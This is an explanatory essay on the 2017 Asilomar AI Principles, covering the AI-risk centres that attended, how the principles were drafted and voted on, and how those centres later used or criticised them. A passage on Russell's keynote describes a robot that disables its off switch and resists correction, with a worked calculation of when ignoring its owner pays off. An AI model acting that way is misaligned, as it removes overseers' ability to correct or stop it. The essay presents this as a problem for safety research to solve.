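# The Heads of AI-Risk Research Centres at the 2017 Asilomar Conference and Their Centres' Later Use of the Principles

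## The six organisations, their leaders in January 2017, and the making of the principles

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and govern artificial intelligence. They came out of Beneficial AI 2017, a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held at Asilomar, on the California coast, from 5 to 8 January 2017. FLI is a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The conference's guests came from AI companies, universities, public bodies and campaign groups, and included the leaders of five other organisations concerned with how AI might affect humanity in the long term.

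An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields.

### The organisations and who led them

The oldest of the six is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023), a submission to a US Senate forum, dates its founding to 2000 and describes its subject as the technical problems of making smarter-than-human AI safe. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2012. In 2013, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it cut back on public outreach and turned to mathematical research. Nate Soares became executive director in 2015. When MIRI reorganised in 2023, it acknowledged that the views of Eliezer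 Yudkowsky, a co-founder, carry a lot of weight in its strategy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005 and, judging by the dates in his *Curriculum Vitae*, directed it until it closed. Philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists worked there on broad questions about humanity's future. In its closing statement, FHI included existential risk and AI governance among the ideas it had helped to start.

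Two of the six organisations are at Cambridge. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) dates from 2012 and studies technological threats that could end in human extinction. According to the University of Cambridge, it was proposed by the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) opened in 2016 with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, and the university named Price as its director when it announced the grant. CFI's remit is wider and less bleak than CSER's. CSaP's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a profile from a Cambridge science-policy network, describes the centre's aim as making the best of AI's opportunities over the coming decades, and lists partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

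FLI dates from March 2014. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* names five founders: Tallinn, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the DeepMind researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the postdoctoral scholar Meia Chita-Tegmark. Tegmark was FLI's president.

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016, a few months before the conference. Its funding came mainly from a $5,555,550 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project. Conn (2016) reported in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that the centre focused on value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour accord with human values. One of its methods was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what a person wants by watching what they do.

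| Organisation | Leaders in January 2017 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, Berkeley | Nate Soares, Executive Director; Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder | Malo Bourgon, Chief Executive Officer; Soares is President |
| FHI, Oxford | Nick Bostrom, founding Director | Closed on 16 April 2024 |
| CSER, Cambridge | Huw Price, Academic Director; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Executive Director; Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, co-founders with Price | Sonja Amadae, Director |
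| FLI | Max Tegmark, President; Tallinn and Anthony Aguirre among the co-founders | Aguirre, President and CEO; Tegmark is Chair |
| CFI, Cambridge | Price, Director; Stephen Cave, Executive Director | Cave, Academic Director; Rachel Adams, Executive Director |
| CHAI, Berkeley | Stuart Russell, Director | Russell, Director; Mark Nitzberg, Executive Director |

Russell is the only head who still holds the same post. *Stuart Russell*, a staff page of the US policy group ARI, lists him as CHAI's director in 2026. *Mark Nitzberg*, a profile on the website of the research group FAR.AI, gives Nitzberg's post.

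FHI is the only one of the six to have closed. FHI says its parent body, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" and did not give the faculty's reasons, so its account is one-sided. Bostrom now runs a smaller body, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

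The change at MIRI was more gradual. Bourgon formally took over in June 2023 after a trial run that began in February. Soares wrote that the move largely formalised the existing arrangement, since Bourgon had run MIRI day to day for years. MIRI's *Team* page shows the same arrangement in 2026. At FLI, Aguirre has succeeded Tegmark as president, and the institute's *Our people* page still lists Tallinn on the board.

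Ó hÉigeartaigh was CSER's interim director until July 2023, when the historian Matthew Connelly came from Columbia University to take over, according to the announcement *New CSER Director Prof Matthew Connelly*. By 2026 Amadae held the post, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People*. That institute has housed both Cambridge centres since its launch, which the directory entry *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge* dates to November 2023. Cave co-directs the institute, which is why CFI's row has a second name. The university advertised the executive directorship as one year of part-time cover from 1 January 2026, in C2D3's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity*.

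Price and Tallinn each appear twice in the table's middle column. Price held office at both CSER and CFI, and Price (2023) confirms that he was academic director of both but gives no dates. Tallinn co-founded both CSER and FLI, and also helped to pay for the conference. Other ties were looser. Russell sat on FLI's scientific advisory board and on the conference's organising committee, and FLI was one of CHAI's funders. The people behind the six organisations involved in Asilomar were therefore a smaller and closer group than that number suggests, and FLI had ties to several of the others before it invited anyone.

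### The conference and the drafting

Asilomar was already known for a meeting in February 1975, when about 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, met there to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, a technique for splicing genes from one organism into another. US funding guidelines followed a year later. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) treats FLI's conference as a descendant of that meeting, with the same invitation-only format and the same product, a set of guiding principles from experts.

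Beneficial AI 2017 was the sequel to an AI conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico in 2015. The programme was published in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017). A workshop for researchers with FLI grants ran from 3 to 5 January. The conference proper opened with a reception on the evening of 5 January and ended after lunch on 8 January. Its half-day sessions covered the economics of automation, whether and how human-level AI might arrive, what would follow if it did, and law, policy and ethics. Most of the heads spoke or sat on panels.

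The organisers began work on the principles well before the conference. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they compiled a long list of views on how to manage AI from existing reports on its opportunities and threats. They condensed the list into a draft set of principles by looking for overlaps and for points they could simplify. Then they surveyed the people who were due to attend. The replies included corrections and new proposals, and the organisers revised the draft heavily before the conference began.

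At the conference, small breakout groups improved some of the draft principles, added several new ones and, in a number of cases, produced competing versions of the same principle. Conn's programme sets aside two hours after lunch for these sessions on both 6 and 7 January. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of the participants. FLI's account gives no rule for choosing between two versions that both reached 90%.

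One signatory, whom the Future of Life Institute interviewed, compared the result to a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier findings. Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House had all published principles or proposals, and the signatory liked that FLI had consolidated them. The comparison is apt, and this pooling makes influence hard to trace. A phrase in the principles may come from an earlier report, FLI's staff, a survey reply or a breakout group. FLI does not credit any wording to an individual in its account, so the account is not evidence that Bostrom or Russell, for example, shaped a particular line. FLI's own part is much clearer. It picked the reports, wrote the first draft and ran both surveys.

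The principles were online by 31 January 2017, when Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reported that more than 1,500 people had signed them. Two days later, Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) put the number in the thousands. Two other sources give later dates, which CSER's count rules out. Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), the page that carries the text, is dated 11 August 2017, and *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I*, from IIIM, an Icelandic AI laboratory whose director attended, places the release in early February. FLI's dates need care in general. Its account of the drafting is dated 18 January 2017 but describes the principles as having "since become" highly influential, so somebody at FLI must have edited it later.

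### What the principles cover

FLI sorted the principles into three groups. Numbers 1 to 5, "Research Issues", concern the aims, funding and culture of AI research, including contact between researchers and policy-makers. Numbers 6 to 18, "Ethics and Values", cover safety, the ability to find out why a system caused harm, explanations for automated decisions in court, privacy, the sharing of AI's benefits, human control and an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Numbers 19 to 23, "Longer-term Issues", are closest to the everyday work of the six organisations. They include not assuming any upper limit on what AI will be able to do, planning against catastrophic and existential risks, and strictly controlling systems that improve or copy themselves.

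Five principles matter most for the later record of the centres and their leaders:

- Principle 4, Research Culture, calls for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among those who research and develop AI.
- Principle 5, Race Avoidance, asks teams to "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards".
- Principle 10, Value Alignment, concerns highly autonomous systems. Their designers should be able to assure that goals and behaviour "align with human values throughout their operation".
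- Principle 20, Importance, holds that advanced AI might bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and deserves care and resources on that scale.
- Principle 23, Common Good, would allow superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and for everyone's benefit "rather than one state or organization".

Nearly all the principles use "should". Three use "must": number 13 on personal liberty, number 21 on catastrophic risk and number 22 on self-improving systems. No principle names a body to check compliance or a penalty for ignoring it. Principle 23 sets a condition on building superintelligence but leaves open whether anyone should build it, so people who disagree about that could both vote for it.

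Blue and Hogan complain that many of the principles are vague, and they single out principle 4, arguing that conflict is also useful in making policy. The complaint has some merit, but loose wording is also to be expected from a procedure that kept only what nine in ten people from rival companies, universities and campaign groups could accept.

### What the 90% threshold allows

The number of people who could withhold support from a principle without causing its rejection depends on how many took part. IIIM gives 150 participants. Conn's page lists 157 people, counting those in the group photograph, one of whom is unidentified, and those absent from it. The list omits at least one speaker, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Blue and Hogan's figure of over 1,000 must be a mistake.

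If 150 people voted, a principle needed 135 votes, so up to 15 people could have opposed it or abstained. If 157 voted, it needed 142, which also leaves 15. All eleven people listed in the table above for January 2017 are in the photograph, and a principle could have passed even if all eleven had voted against it. There is no sign that this happened, and it would be very odd for a principle like value alignment, which was CHAI's whole programme. But FLI has published no tally, by name or by principle, that would show whether it happened for any of the 23 principles.

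The threshold also applied to each principle separately, not to the list as a whole. Fifteen withheld votes on each of 23 principles makes 345, or more than two per participant, so all 23 could in theory have passed without anyone supporting the full set. Someone who disliked one of the longer-term principles probably disliked others like it, though, so many participants may well have backed all 23. The 90% figure does not establish this, and a leader's attendance at Asilomar is not evidence that they agreed with any given principle.

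The 90% was also a share of a group that FLI had chosen. Blue and Hogan argue that the format let the people who develop AI set the terms of debate and left the public to react. The meeting was much smaller than they thought, which rather helps their case. The guest list was less one-sided than their argument implies, since it included speakers from Human Rights Watch, the American Civil Liberties Union and a United Nations research institute, but these were still invited experts.

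Signing the principles was a separate, more deliberate step, and even signatories had reservations. Francesca Rossi of IBM thought principle 10 was too narrow because it left out systems that work closely alongside people. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Future of Life Institute that principle 19, on not assuming limits to AI's capabilities, was right as worded. But it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he was much more worried about job losses.

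## What the conference record and the signature list show

### What each leader did

All eleven leaders went to Asilomar, but some had far more to do there than others. The table below follows Conn's programme for the workshop and the conference.

| Leader | Workshop, 3–5 January | Conference, 5–8 January |
|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark (FLI) | None | Welcome remarks; moderator of the superintelligence panel |
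| Anthony Aguirre (FLI) | Panel on prediction | None |
| Jaan Tallinn (FLI, CSER) | Moderator of the panel on prediction | Talk and panel on superintelligence |
| Stuart Russell (CHAI) | Talk on value learning | Opening-day keynote; superintelligence panel |
| Nick Bostrom (FHI) | Talk on governance and ethics | Talk and panel on superintelligence |
| Nate Soares (MIRI) | None | Panel on technical research |
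| Eliezer Yudkowsky (MIRI) | Panel on what could go wrong with advanced AI | None |
| Martin Rees (CSER) | None | Panel on policy and governance |
| Huw Price (CSER, CFI) | None | Panel on AI and ethics |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (CSER) | None | None |
| Stephen Cave (CFI) | None | None |

Besides Russell and Tallinn, two other leaders, Tegmark and Aguirre, helped organise the event. Both were local organisers, and Tegmark also sat with Russell on the scientific organising committee. FLI credits the early drafting only to "the organisers", so Russell may have had a say in the principles before most of the guests saw them.

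Attendees without a speaking slot could still have influenced the principles through the breakout groups, which rewrote them. Conn's programme does not record who sat in which group. Ó hÉigeartaigh said afterwards, in a statement that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published, that the centre's "researchers and advisers helped develop and agree" the principles, but he did not name those people.

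The public record is also selective. The conference ran under what Conn calls a "FrieNDA", an informal promise of discretion, and FLI posted only the videos and slides that speakers had approved, which Conn expected to be nearly all of them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, published his impressions in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). Conference policy discouraged reports of who said what, so he mostly left names out, and his notes are good evidence of what people discussed but of little use for establishing any one leader's views.

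### Russell on machines that accept being switched off

Russell presented CHAI's research programme in the keynote. The slides, *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), start from the premise that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than people because they will take in more information and look further ahead. Russell saw a danger in systems that are extremely good at achieving something other than what people really want. Almost any goal gives a machine reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, since, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with the wrong goal would therefore tend to resist correction.

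MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) labelled the talk "Russell on corrigibility". A corrigible system does not resist when people try to correct it or shut it down. Russell's slides do not use the word, but they cover its simplest case, the off-switch problem, in which a robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its own off switch. Russell proposed that, instead of having a fixed objective, the robot should aim to realise human values, start out unsure what they are, and treat human behaviour as the best evidence about them.

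A made-up example shows why uncertainty helps. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

- If the robot disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it shuts itself down, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the plan and leaves the switch alone, a well-informed owner will stop the plan only when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

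The robot does best by leaving the owner in control. Russell stated as a general theorem that it is in the robot's interest to let the human switch it off. The advantage disappears if the robot is already certain what the owner wants, because the owner's decision then gives it no new information.

The argument also depends on the owner being a decent judge. If the owner makes the wrong call with probability *p*, whether the plan is good or bad, the value of deferring falls to 6 − 10*p*. When *p* is above 0.4, this value is less than 2 and the robot does better by ignoring the owner. Russell was aware of this sort of difficulty, and his slides described humans as irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, among other things.

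Russell treated the relationship between person and machine as a two-player game in which both want the same outcome but only the person knows what it is. In the best solutions, the robot asks questions before acting and the person has a reason to teach it. An earlier workshop talk, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), described this kind of value alignment as one of several approaches to good AI, alongside restricting what a system can do and putting constraints on a smart one. In the later keynote, Russell called for the whole field to reorient itself towards provably beneficial systems. The slide with that appeal names CHAI first, then FHI, CSER, CFI, MIRI and FLI, along with OpenAI and several other bodies.

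The idea seems to have been well received. Alexander wrote that "a whole bunch of problems go away" if an AI treats rewards as information about a goal it only partly understands. The technical people he listened to thought this was possible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, from the ground up. Slate Star Codex does not attribute the idea to Russell, though it closely matches the keynote.

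### Bostrom on openness, and the other talks

Bostrom spoke on the second day about who should share what. In his slides, *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (Bostrom, 2017), he predicted that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence and listed three tasks for making that go well: solving intelligence, solving control in a way that scales to more capable systems, and solving governance. Most of his argument was about governance.

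Bostrom observed that openness narrows the gap between the leading developer and the nearest follower. He suggested that the lead might be a couple of years if developers share little and a few months if they share a lot. With complete openness, it falls to zero. One benefit of a narrow gap is that it makes it harder for a small group to keep all the gains from AI for itself.

It also leaves the leader with less time. Suppose making a finished system safe takes another six months. A developer two years ahead can wait and still be ahead, but one three months ahead will lose the lead by waiting, and may decide not to. The same pressure arises if a safe system at first performs worse than an unsafe one. Bostrom marked both cases "doom". He added a third, which he called the vulnerable world hypothesis, in which any small and reasonably competent group with access to some level of technology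 could destroy the world. If that is true of the world after advanced AI, spreading the technology widely would be fatal even if the AI systems were under control.

Bostrom advised "openness for now", combined with preparation for a time when openness might become dangerous. The leading groups should learn to coordinate their research, or ideally to pool it, and should be able to hold back science and algorithms until it is safe to release them. They should also commit themselves credibly to sharing the benefits and influence they gain from AI. Without such a commitment, it is hard to see why outsiders would trust them to keep secrets.

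Tallinn spoke in the same session, but his talk attracted less notice at the time. The Future of Life Institute and MIRI newsletters both highlighted Bostrom's talk but not Tallinn's. Soares, Rees and Price appeared only on panels. MIRI highlighted an exchange between Soares and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook. LeCun is not listed as a panellist in Conn's programme, so he probably spoke from the audience.

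### The panel on superintelligence

Russell, Bostrom and Tallinn joined six others, including Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, for the conference's best-known panel. Tegmark, the moderator, began by asking whether superintelligence was possible. According to Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*, all nine panellists thought it was. Tegmark then asked whether it would happen, and offered "yes", "no" and "it's complicated" as answers. Russell and Tallinn were among those who said yes. Bostrom was more cautious and said "probably".

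Accounts differ on how the panellists answered the next question, how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017) says that every panellist except Musk expected it to take years. Marketing AI Institute reports that several panellists expected years and "others" expected days, but it quotes only Musk in favour of days. The first version is therefore somewhat more likely, and would mean that Russell, Bostrom and Tallinn all expected years. Tegmark said on stage that the answer matters because people would have time to react to a transition that takes years, but not to one that takes days.

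These answers fit principles 19 and 20, on the possible limits and the importance of advanced AI, but they are not a sample of opinion at the conference or in the field. Alexander noticed some researchers there who were publicly sceptical about superintelligence. He thought the event created a shared belief that everyone valued alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

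### The leaders' ideas beside the text

Principle 23, Common Good, has the clearest precedent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals". Principle 23 has the same two conditions in the opposite order and uses the same phrase about ethical ideals. Its main addition is the ending, "rather than one state or organization".

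The match is so close that somebody involved in the drafting almost certainly took the wording from Bostrom, directly or through a report that had borrowed it. That person need not have been Bostrom himself, since the people at FLI were familiar with the book. The idea also came up at the conference before the first breakout session. On the opening morning, Krakovna (2017) reviewed the work of FLI's grant recipients and summed up Bostrom's project as a search for policy goals in the move to machine intelligence: "efficiency, coordination, common good".

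Principle 23 is vaguer than its source in one respect, because it does not suggest how a company might comply. In the book, Bostrom suggested that a company could adopt a "windfall clause", keeping its profits up to some very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and sharing anything above that with all of humanity. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), Patrick Lin, a philosopher of technology who signed the principles, said that Principle 23 might be the most ambitious of them, and that the hard part would be finding values that people really do share.

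The link between Russell and principle 10, Value Alignment, is looser. The principle is named after a term Russell used constantly, and its requirement that designers be able to "assure" alignment resembles his search for proofs that a system is beneficial. But by 2017 the term was in use across the field. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, records that a panel including the heads of two of the six organisations had already discussed the importance of value alignment in June 2015.

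Principle 10 is also narrower than the keynote, since it covers only "highly autonomous" systems. Russell argued that even machines of less than human intelligence need value alignment if they work around people, and illustrated the point with a mock headline about a household robot that cooks the family's kitten for dinner. Rossi's complaint that the principle is too narrow is consistent with this argument, and Russell would probably have written a broader principle on his own.

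Lin's objection applies to the keynote as much as to the principle. Lin argued that it is not enough for an AI to align perfectly with whatever values people give it, because some people's values are bad. Russell's slides deal mainly with how a machine could learn what people want. They describe humans as "heterogeneous" but do not address whose wants should prevail when they conflict.

Bostrom's published view partly conflicts with principle 4, Research Culture, which calls for transparency with no time limit or exceptions. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he argued that more openness would probably do good in the short term, and that openness about safety methods and goals was likely to be good in the long term too. But he thought openness about source code and scientific results could intensify competition just as advanced AI arrived and put any developer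 who slowed down for safety at a disadvantage.

How serious the conflict is depends on what "transparency" means in principle 4. Bostrom could easily accept being honest about goals and safety work, but he could accept publishing algorithms only for the time being. Principle 5, on cooperating to avoid cutting corners on safety, is much closer to the advice in his talk, and others at Asilomar shared this concern. According to Slate Star Codex, attendees discussed how two teams equally close to superintelligence would probably both skip safety testing if the first to finish stood to gain a great deal.

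Such comparisons can show where an idea came from more easily than who put it into the text. Alexander's description of the discussions suggests that many people shaped the principles. He thought most of the drafts were "generic platitudes". At his table a philosophy professor led a calm discussion to what seemed the obvious answer, while people at other tables, he heard, "did everything short of come to blows".

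### Who signed

The Future of Life Institute's page for the principles has a counter showing 5,720 signatures. An older line further down the page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, or 3,542 in all. FLI displays only some of the names under the text, after the words "The list of signatories includes", and links to the full list separately.

A third-party copy of the displayed signatory list from August 2018 names seven of the eleven leaders.

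| Leader | In the displayed list, August 2018 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell (CHAI) | Yes | 33rd Square named Russell as a signatory in February 2017 |
| Nate Soares (MIRI) | Yes | MIRI reported that its staff had signed, without naming them |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky (MIRI) | Yes | As for Soares |
| Max Tegmark (FLI) | Yes | None found |
| Anthony Aguirre (FLI) | Yes | None found |
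| Jaan Tallinn (FLI, CSER) | Yes | None found |
| Huw Price (CSER, CFI) | Yes | None found |
| Nick Bostrom (FHI) | No | None found |
| Martin Rees (CSER) | No | None found |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (CSER) | No | Praised the principles, without saying that he had signed |
| Stephen Cave (CFI) | No | None found |

The seven positive entries are fairly reliable. Anyone could add a name through FLI's online form, and FLI still invites people to report signatures added in error. But these seven people knew FLI well, and three had co-founded it, so a false entry for one of them would probably not have lasted from early 2017 to August 2018.

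The four negative entries show much less, because someone can be on the full list without being displayed. Bostrom and Rees were among the most famous people at the conference, and FLI had every reason to display their signatures, so their absence is some evidence that they had not signed by then. FLI had less reason to display Ó hÉigeartaigh or Cave, who were not widely known, so their absence is weaker evidence. Even if Bostrom and Rees had not signed, that would not mean they had refused, since some people avoid open letters as a rule and others never get round to signing them.

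Five of the six organisations had at least one leader who signed. The exception is FHI, whose only head, Bostrom, did not sign. There is no evidence that his doubts about openness and principle 4 kept him from signing, and principle 23 nearly restates his own proposal.

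## What the centres' own reports and research show

CSER and MIRI publicised the Asilomar principles within weeks of the conference, while FHI reported on the conference without mentioning them. Researchers at FHI and CFI later cited the list as a whole rather than any particular principle. Stephen Cave, who had attended the conference, co-wrote the most developed criticism of the principles, which came from CFI.

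### CSER and CFI: from Asilomar to Tokyo

In its conference report of 31 January 2017, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) described the principles as a major outcome and invited readers to consider signing. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that CSER people had helped to develop them and that he hoped more partners from around the world would join the conversation. Neither he nor the centre picked out a particular principle or said what CSER would do differently because of the list.

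On 12 October 2017, nine months after Asilomar, the two Cambridge centres, CSER and CFI, held a one-day meeting called Beneficial AI Tokyo with an AI research centre at the University of Tokyo and Araya, a Tokyo start-up. CSER wrote in its *AI & Society Symposium* (2017) that the meeting "carried forward the spirit" of the conferences in Puerto Rico and Asilomar. Several of the same people took part. According to the University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo*, Price and Ryota Kanai, the head of Araya, opened the day and chaired the closing panel. Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke on the panel for non-profits, Tallinn moderated the one for companies, and Aguirre sat on the advisory council.

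The organisers' starting point was that most groups working on beneficial AI were Western, and mainly from English-speaking countries. Kanai (金井), in *AI and SocietyとBeneficial AI Tokyoのご報告*, a report in Japanese, described the problem from Japan's perspective, writing that groups such as CFI and FLI were settling on guidelines for AI through meetings like Asilomar and that Japan needed to connect with them. Kanai counted 90 participants and CSER about 100, more than half of them from Japan and nearby countries. As at Asilomar, a rule barred participants from reporting who had said what, which encouraged them to speak freely.

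The participants endorsed a four-paragraph joint text. *The Tokyo Statement*, from the University of Tokyo, does not mention the Asilomar principles, though it covers some of the same topics.

| Subject | Asilomar principles | Tokyo Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety (5) | People should tackle the challenges of beneficial AI through cooperation, "not competition" |
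| Safety | Systems should be safe, and verifiably so where feasible (6) | Systems should be "demonstrably safe, reliable and robust" |
| Values | Highly autonomous systems should align with "human values" (10) | AI should align with the values of the communities that will live with it |
| Who takes part | Researchers, developers and policy-makers (3 and 4) | Civil society, industry, academia and policy-makers, from all cultures and nations |
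| Superintelligence and existential risk | Five longer-term principles (19–23) | Nothing |

The most important difference is in the row on values. Suppose a company sells software for monitoring employees in two countries, one of which regards such monitoring as normal and the other as an intrusion. Under the Tokyo wording, the software should behave differently in each. Principle 10 does not settle how it should behave, because it does not specify whose values count when people disagree. The Tokyo wording is clearer but more open to Patrick Lin's objection that some people's values are bad. A community might want an AI system that discriminates against a minority, and the Tokyo statement has no equivalent of principle 11, which calls for compatibility with human dignity, rights and freedoms.

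CSER and CFI therefore took the format and aims of Asilomar to Tokyo, but helped to produce a new statement instead of asking participants to sign the existing principles. That was probably sensible, because a finished list from a conference in California would not have suited a meeting about giving other countries a voice.

One of the thirteen discussion topics in Tokyo was how to avoid an AI arms race. A month later, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, two of the leaders who had been at Asilomar, finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They observed that people were increasingly describing AI development as a race, sometimes in military terms. They thought the language reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and states such as China had announced plans to lead the world in AI. Their subject is close to principle 5, Race Avoidance, but the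 resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because in 2013, four years before the principle was drafted, FHI had already published a model of how an AI race could erode safety.

### CFI's case against relying on principles

CFI's main contribution was a criticism of lists of AI principles in general. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) puts the Asilomar principles first in a short history of such lists, followed by those from computing associations, the Partnership on AI, Google and a committee of the UK House of Lords. The lists overlapped a great deal, and nearly all included the principles that AI should serve the common good, avoid harm, and respect fairness, privacy and autonomy.

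Whittlestone and colleagues were unsure how much this agreement meant. Different groups might have reached the same conclusions independently, or they might have read the same papers and borrowed from one another, and there was certainly some borrowing at Asilomar.

They argue that broad principles do little to guide action. Almost anyone can support "the benefit of humanity", because the phrase commits them to very little. They also argue that principles conflict once people apply them to real cases, and that people can accept the same word, such as "fairness", while meaning different things by it. A list that everyone accepts may therefore postpone the difficult arguments instead of settling them.

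Their main example of a conflict is medical diagnosis. The House of Lords committee had proposed that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. But some algorithms can diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors, even though they can't provide a full explanation of their diagnoses.

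Some invented numbers make the cost of such a rule easier to see. Suppose that 1,000 patients have a disease, and that three methods of diagnosis produce equally few false alarms:

- Doctors working alone find 850 of the cases.
- A system that can explain its decisions finds 880.
- A more complex system that cannot explain them finds 920.

The committee's rule excludes the third method, so the best permitted option misses 40 cases that the hospital could have found. That loss might be acceptable, since explanations help doctors to notice mistakes and patients to challenge them. But the rule would be the same if the difference were 4 cases or 400. Whittlestone and colleagues thought that in some situations everyone affected might prefer the more accurate system, and that a flat ban does not allow for this.

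This example mostly does not apply to the Asilomar principles. Principle 8 requires a satisfactory explanation only when an autonomous system takes part in judicial decisions. Under Principle 7, people should be able to find out why a system caused harm, which could be a problem for the third method after a wrong diagnosis, but the principle does not require an explanation of every decision.

The paper's case of Google DeepMind's work with the Royal Free Hospital in London fits the Asilomar principles better. The aim of detecting acute kidney injury earlier conflicted with the privacy of patients' data. Principle 12 would give people control over the data they generate, while under principle 14, AI should benefit as many people as possible. The list does not rank the two principles, so a hospital that accepts both still has to decide how much data to share and on what terms. Bostrom's work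 on openness suggests a similar conflict between principles 4 and 5.

Whittlestone and colleagues wanted researchers to study these tensions directly, and they distinguished two kinds. In a strict trade-off, more of one value always means less of another, so society has to choose. They regarded this choice as a political decision that needs wide public involvement, since a cost-benefit analysis can hide value judgements. Other tensions exist only because of the current state of technology or society. Better methods might, for example, make accurate systems easier to explain, so the right response may be to fund research or to wait. While they wait, however, people go without the benefits.

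The best reply is that nobody should expect a list of principles to be enough on its own. Whittlestone and colleagues themselves thought that agreeing on principles was valuable. Principles condense complicated issues into a few points that people from different fields can understand, and they can become the basis for professional codes, standards and laws. Medicine has used four broad principles for decades: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Their leading defenders, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, never claimed that these were sufficient, and held that people also need an account of how to apply them to specific cases and balance them when they conflict.

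A more precise list might also have failed to win agreement. Whittlestone and colleagues gave the example of companies promising not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. Such a promise is specific enough for outsiders to hold a company to it, but it covers only one sector and many people reject it. FLI kept only principles with at least 90% support, so it could have included few like this.

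This reply is a good defence of the Asilomar principles as a first step but a poor one of treating them as a finished policy, because the list has no procedure for the balancing that Beauchamp and Childress thought essential. CFI took the same position in a longer report with the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that helped to fund the paper. *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI* welcomes the existing sets of principles as an important step, then criticises them for unclear concepts, too little attention to tensions between values, and too little evidence about what the technology can do. The foundation announced the report under a blunter headline, *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’*.

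In their criticism, Whittlestone and colleagues gave less attention to the part of the Asilomar list that most concerned the other centres. The four tensions they considered most important involve privacy, fair treatment, personalised services and the effects of automation on people's lives, and they chose these because they mattered for uses of AI at the time. They warned that short-term benefits could damage long-term values, but did not examine principles 19 to 23 or the control of superintelligence.

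### FHI: a few citations of the whole list

The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) mentioned the conference in its update for the first three months of the year, but not the principles. It valued the event as a chance to meet colleagues and exchange ideas. Bostrom and at least four other FHI researchers (Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar, Toby Ord and Eric Drexler) took part, and the principles were already public, so FHI had plenty of opportunity to notice them. But the update is a brief list of activities, so the omission is not evidence of disapproval.

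FHI's researchers did cite the principles later. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who led its Centre for the Governance of AI, tried to map the whole field in his research agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018). He asked which values and principles different groups could coordinate around. In a footnote, he cited the Asilomar list as a statement of "some broadly appealing principles", next to a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger for a global AI charter. He did not use any single principle there. The main text gives more room to a list of policy aims that Dafoe had drawn up with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn.

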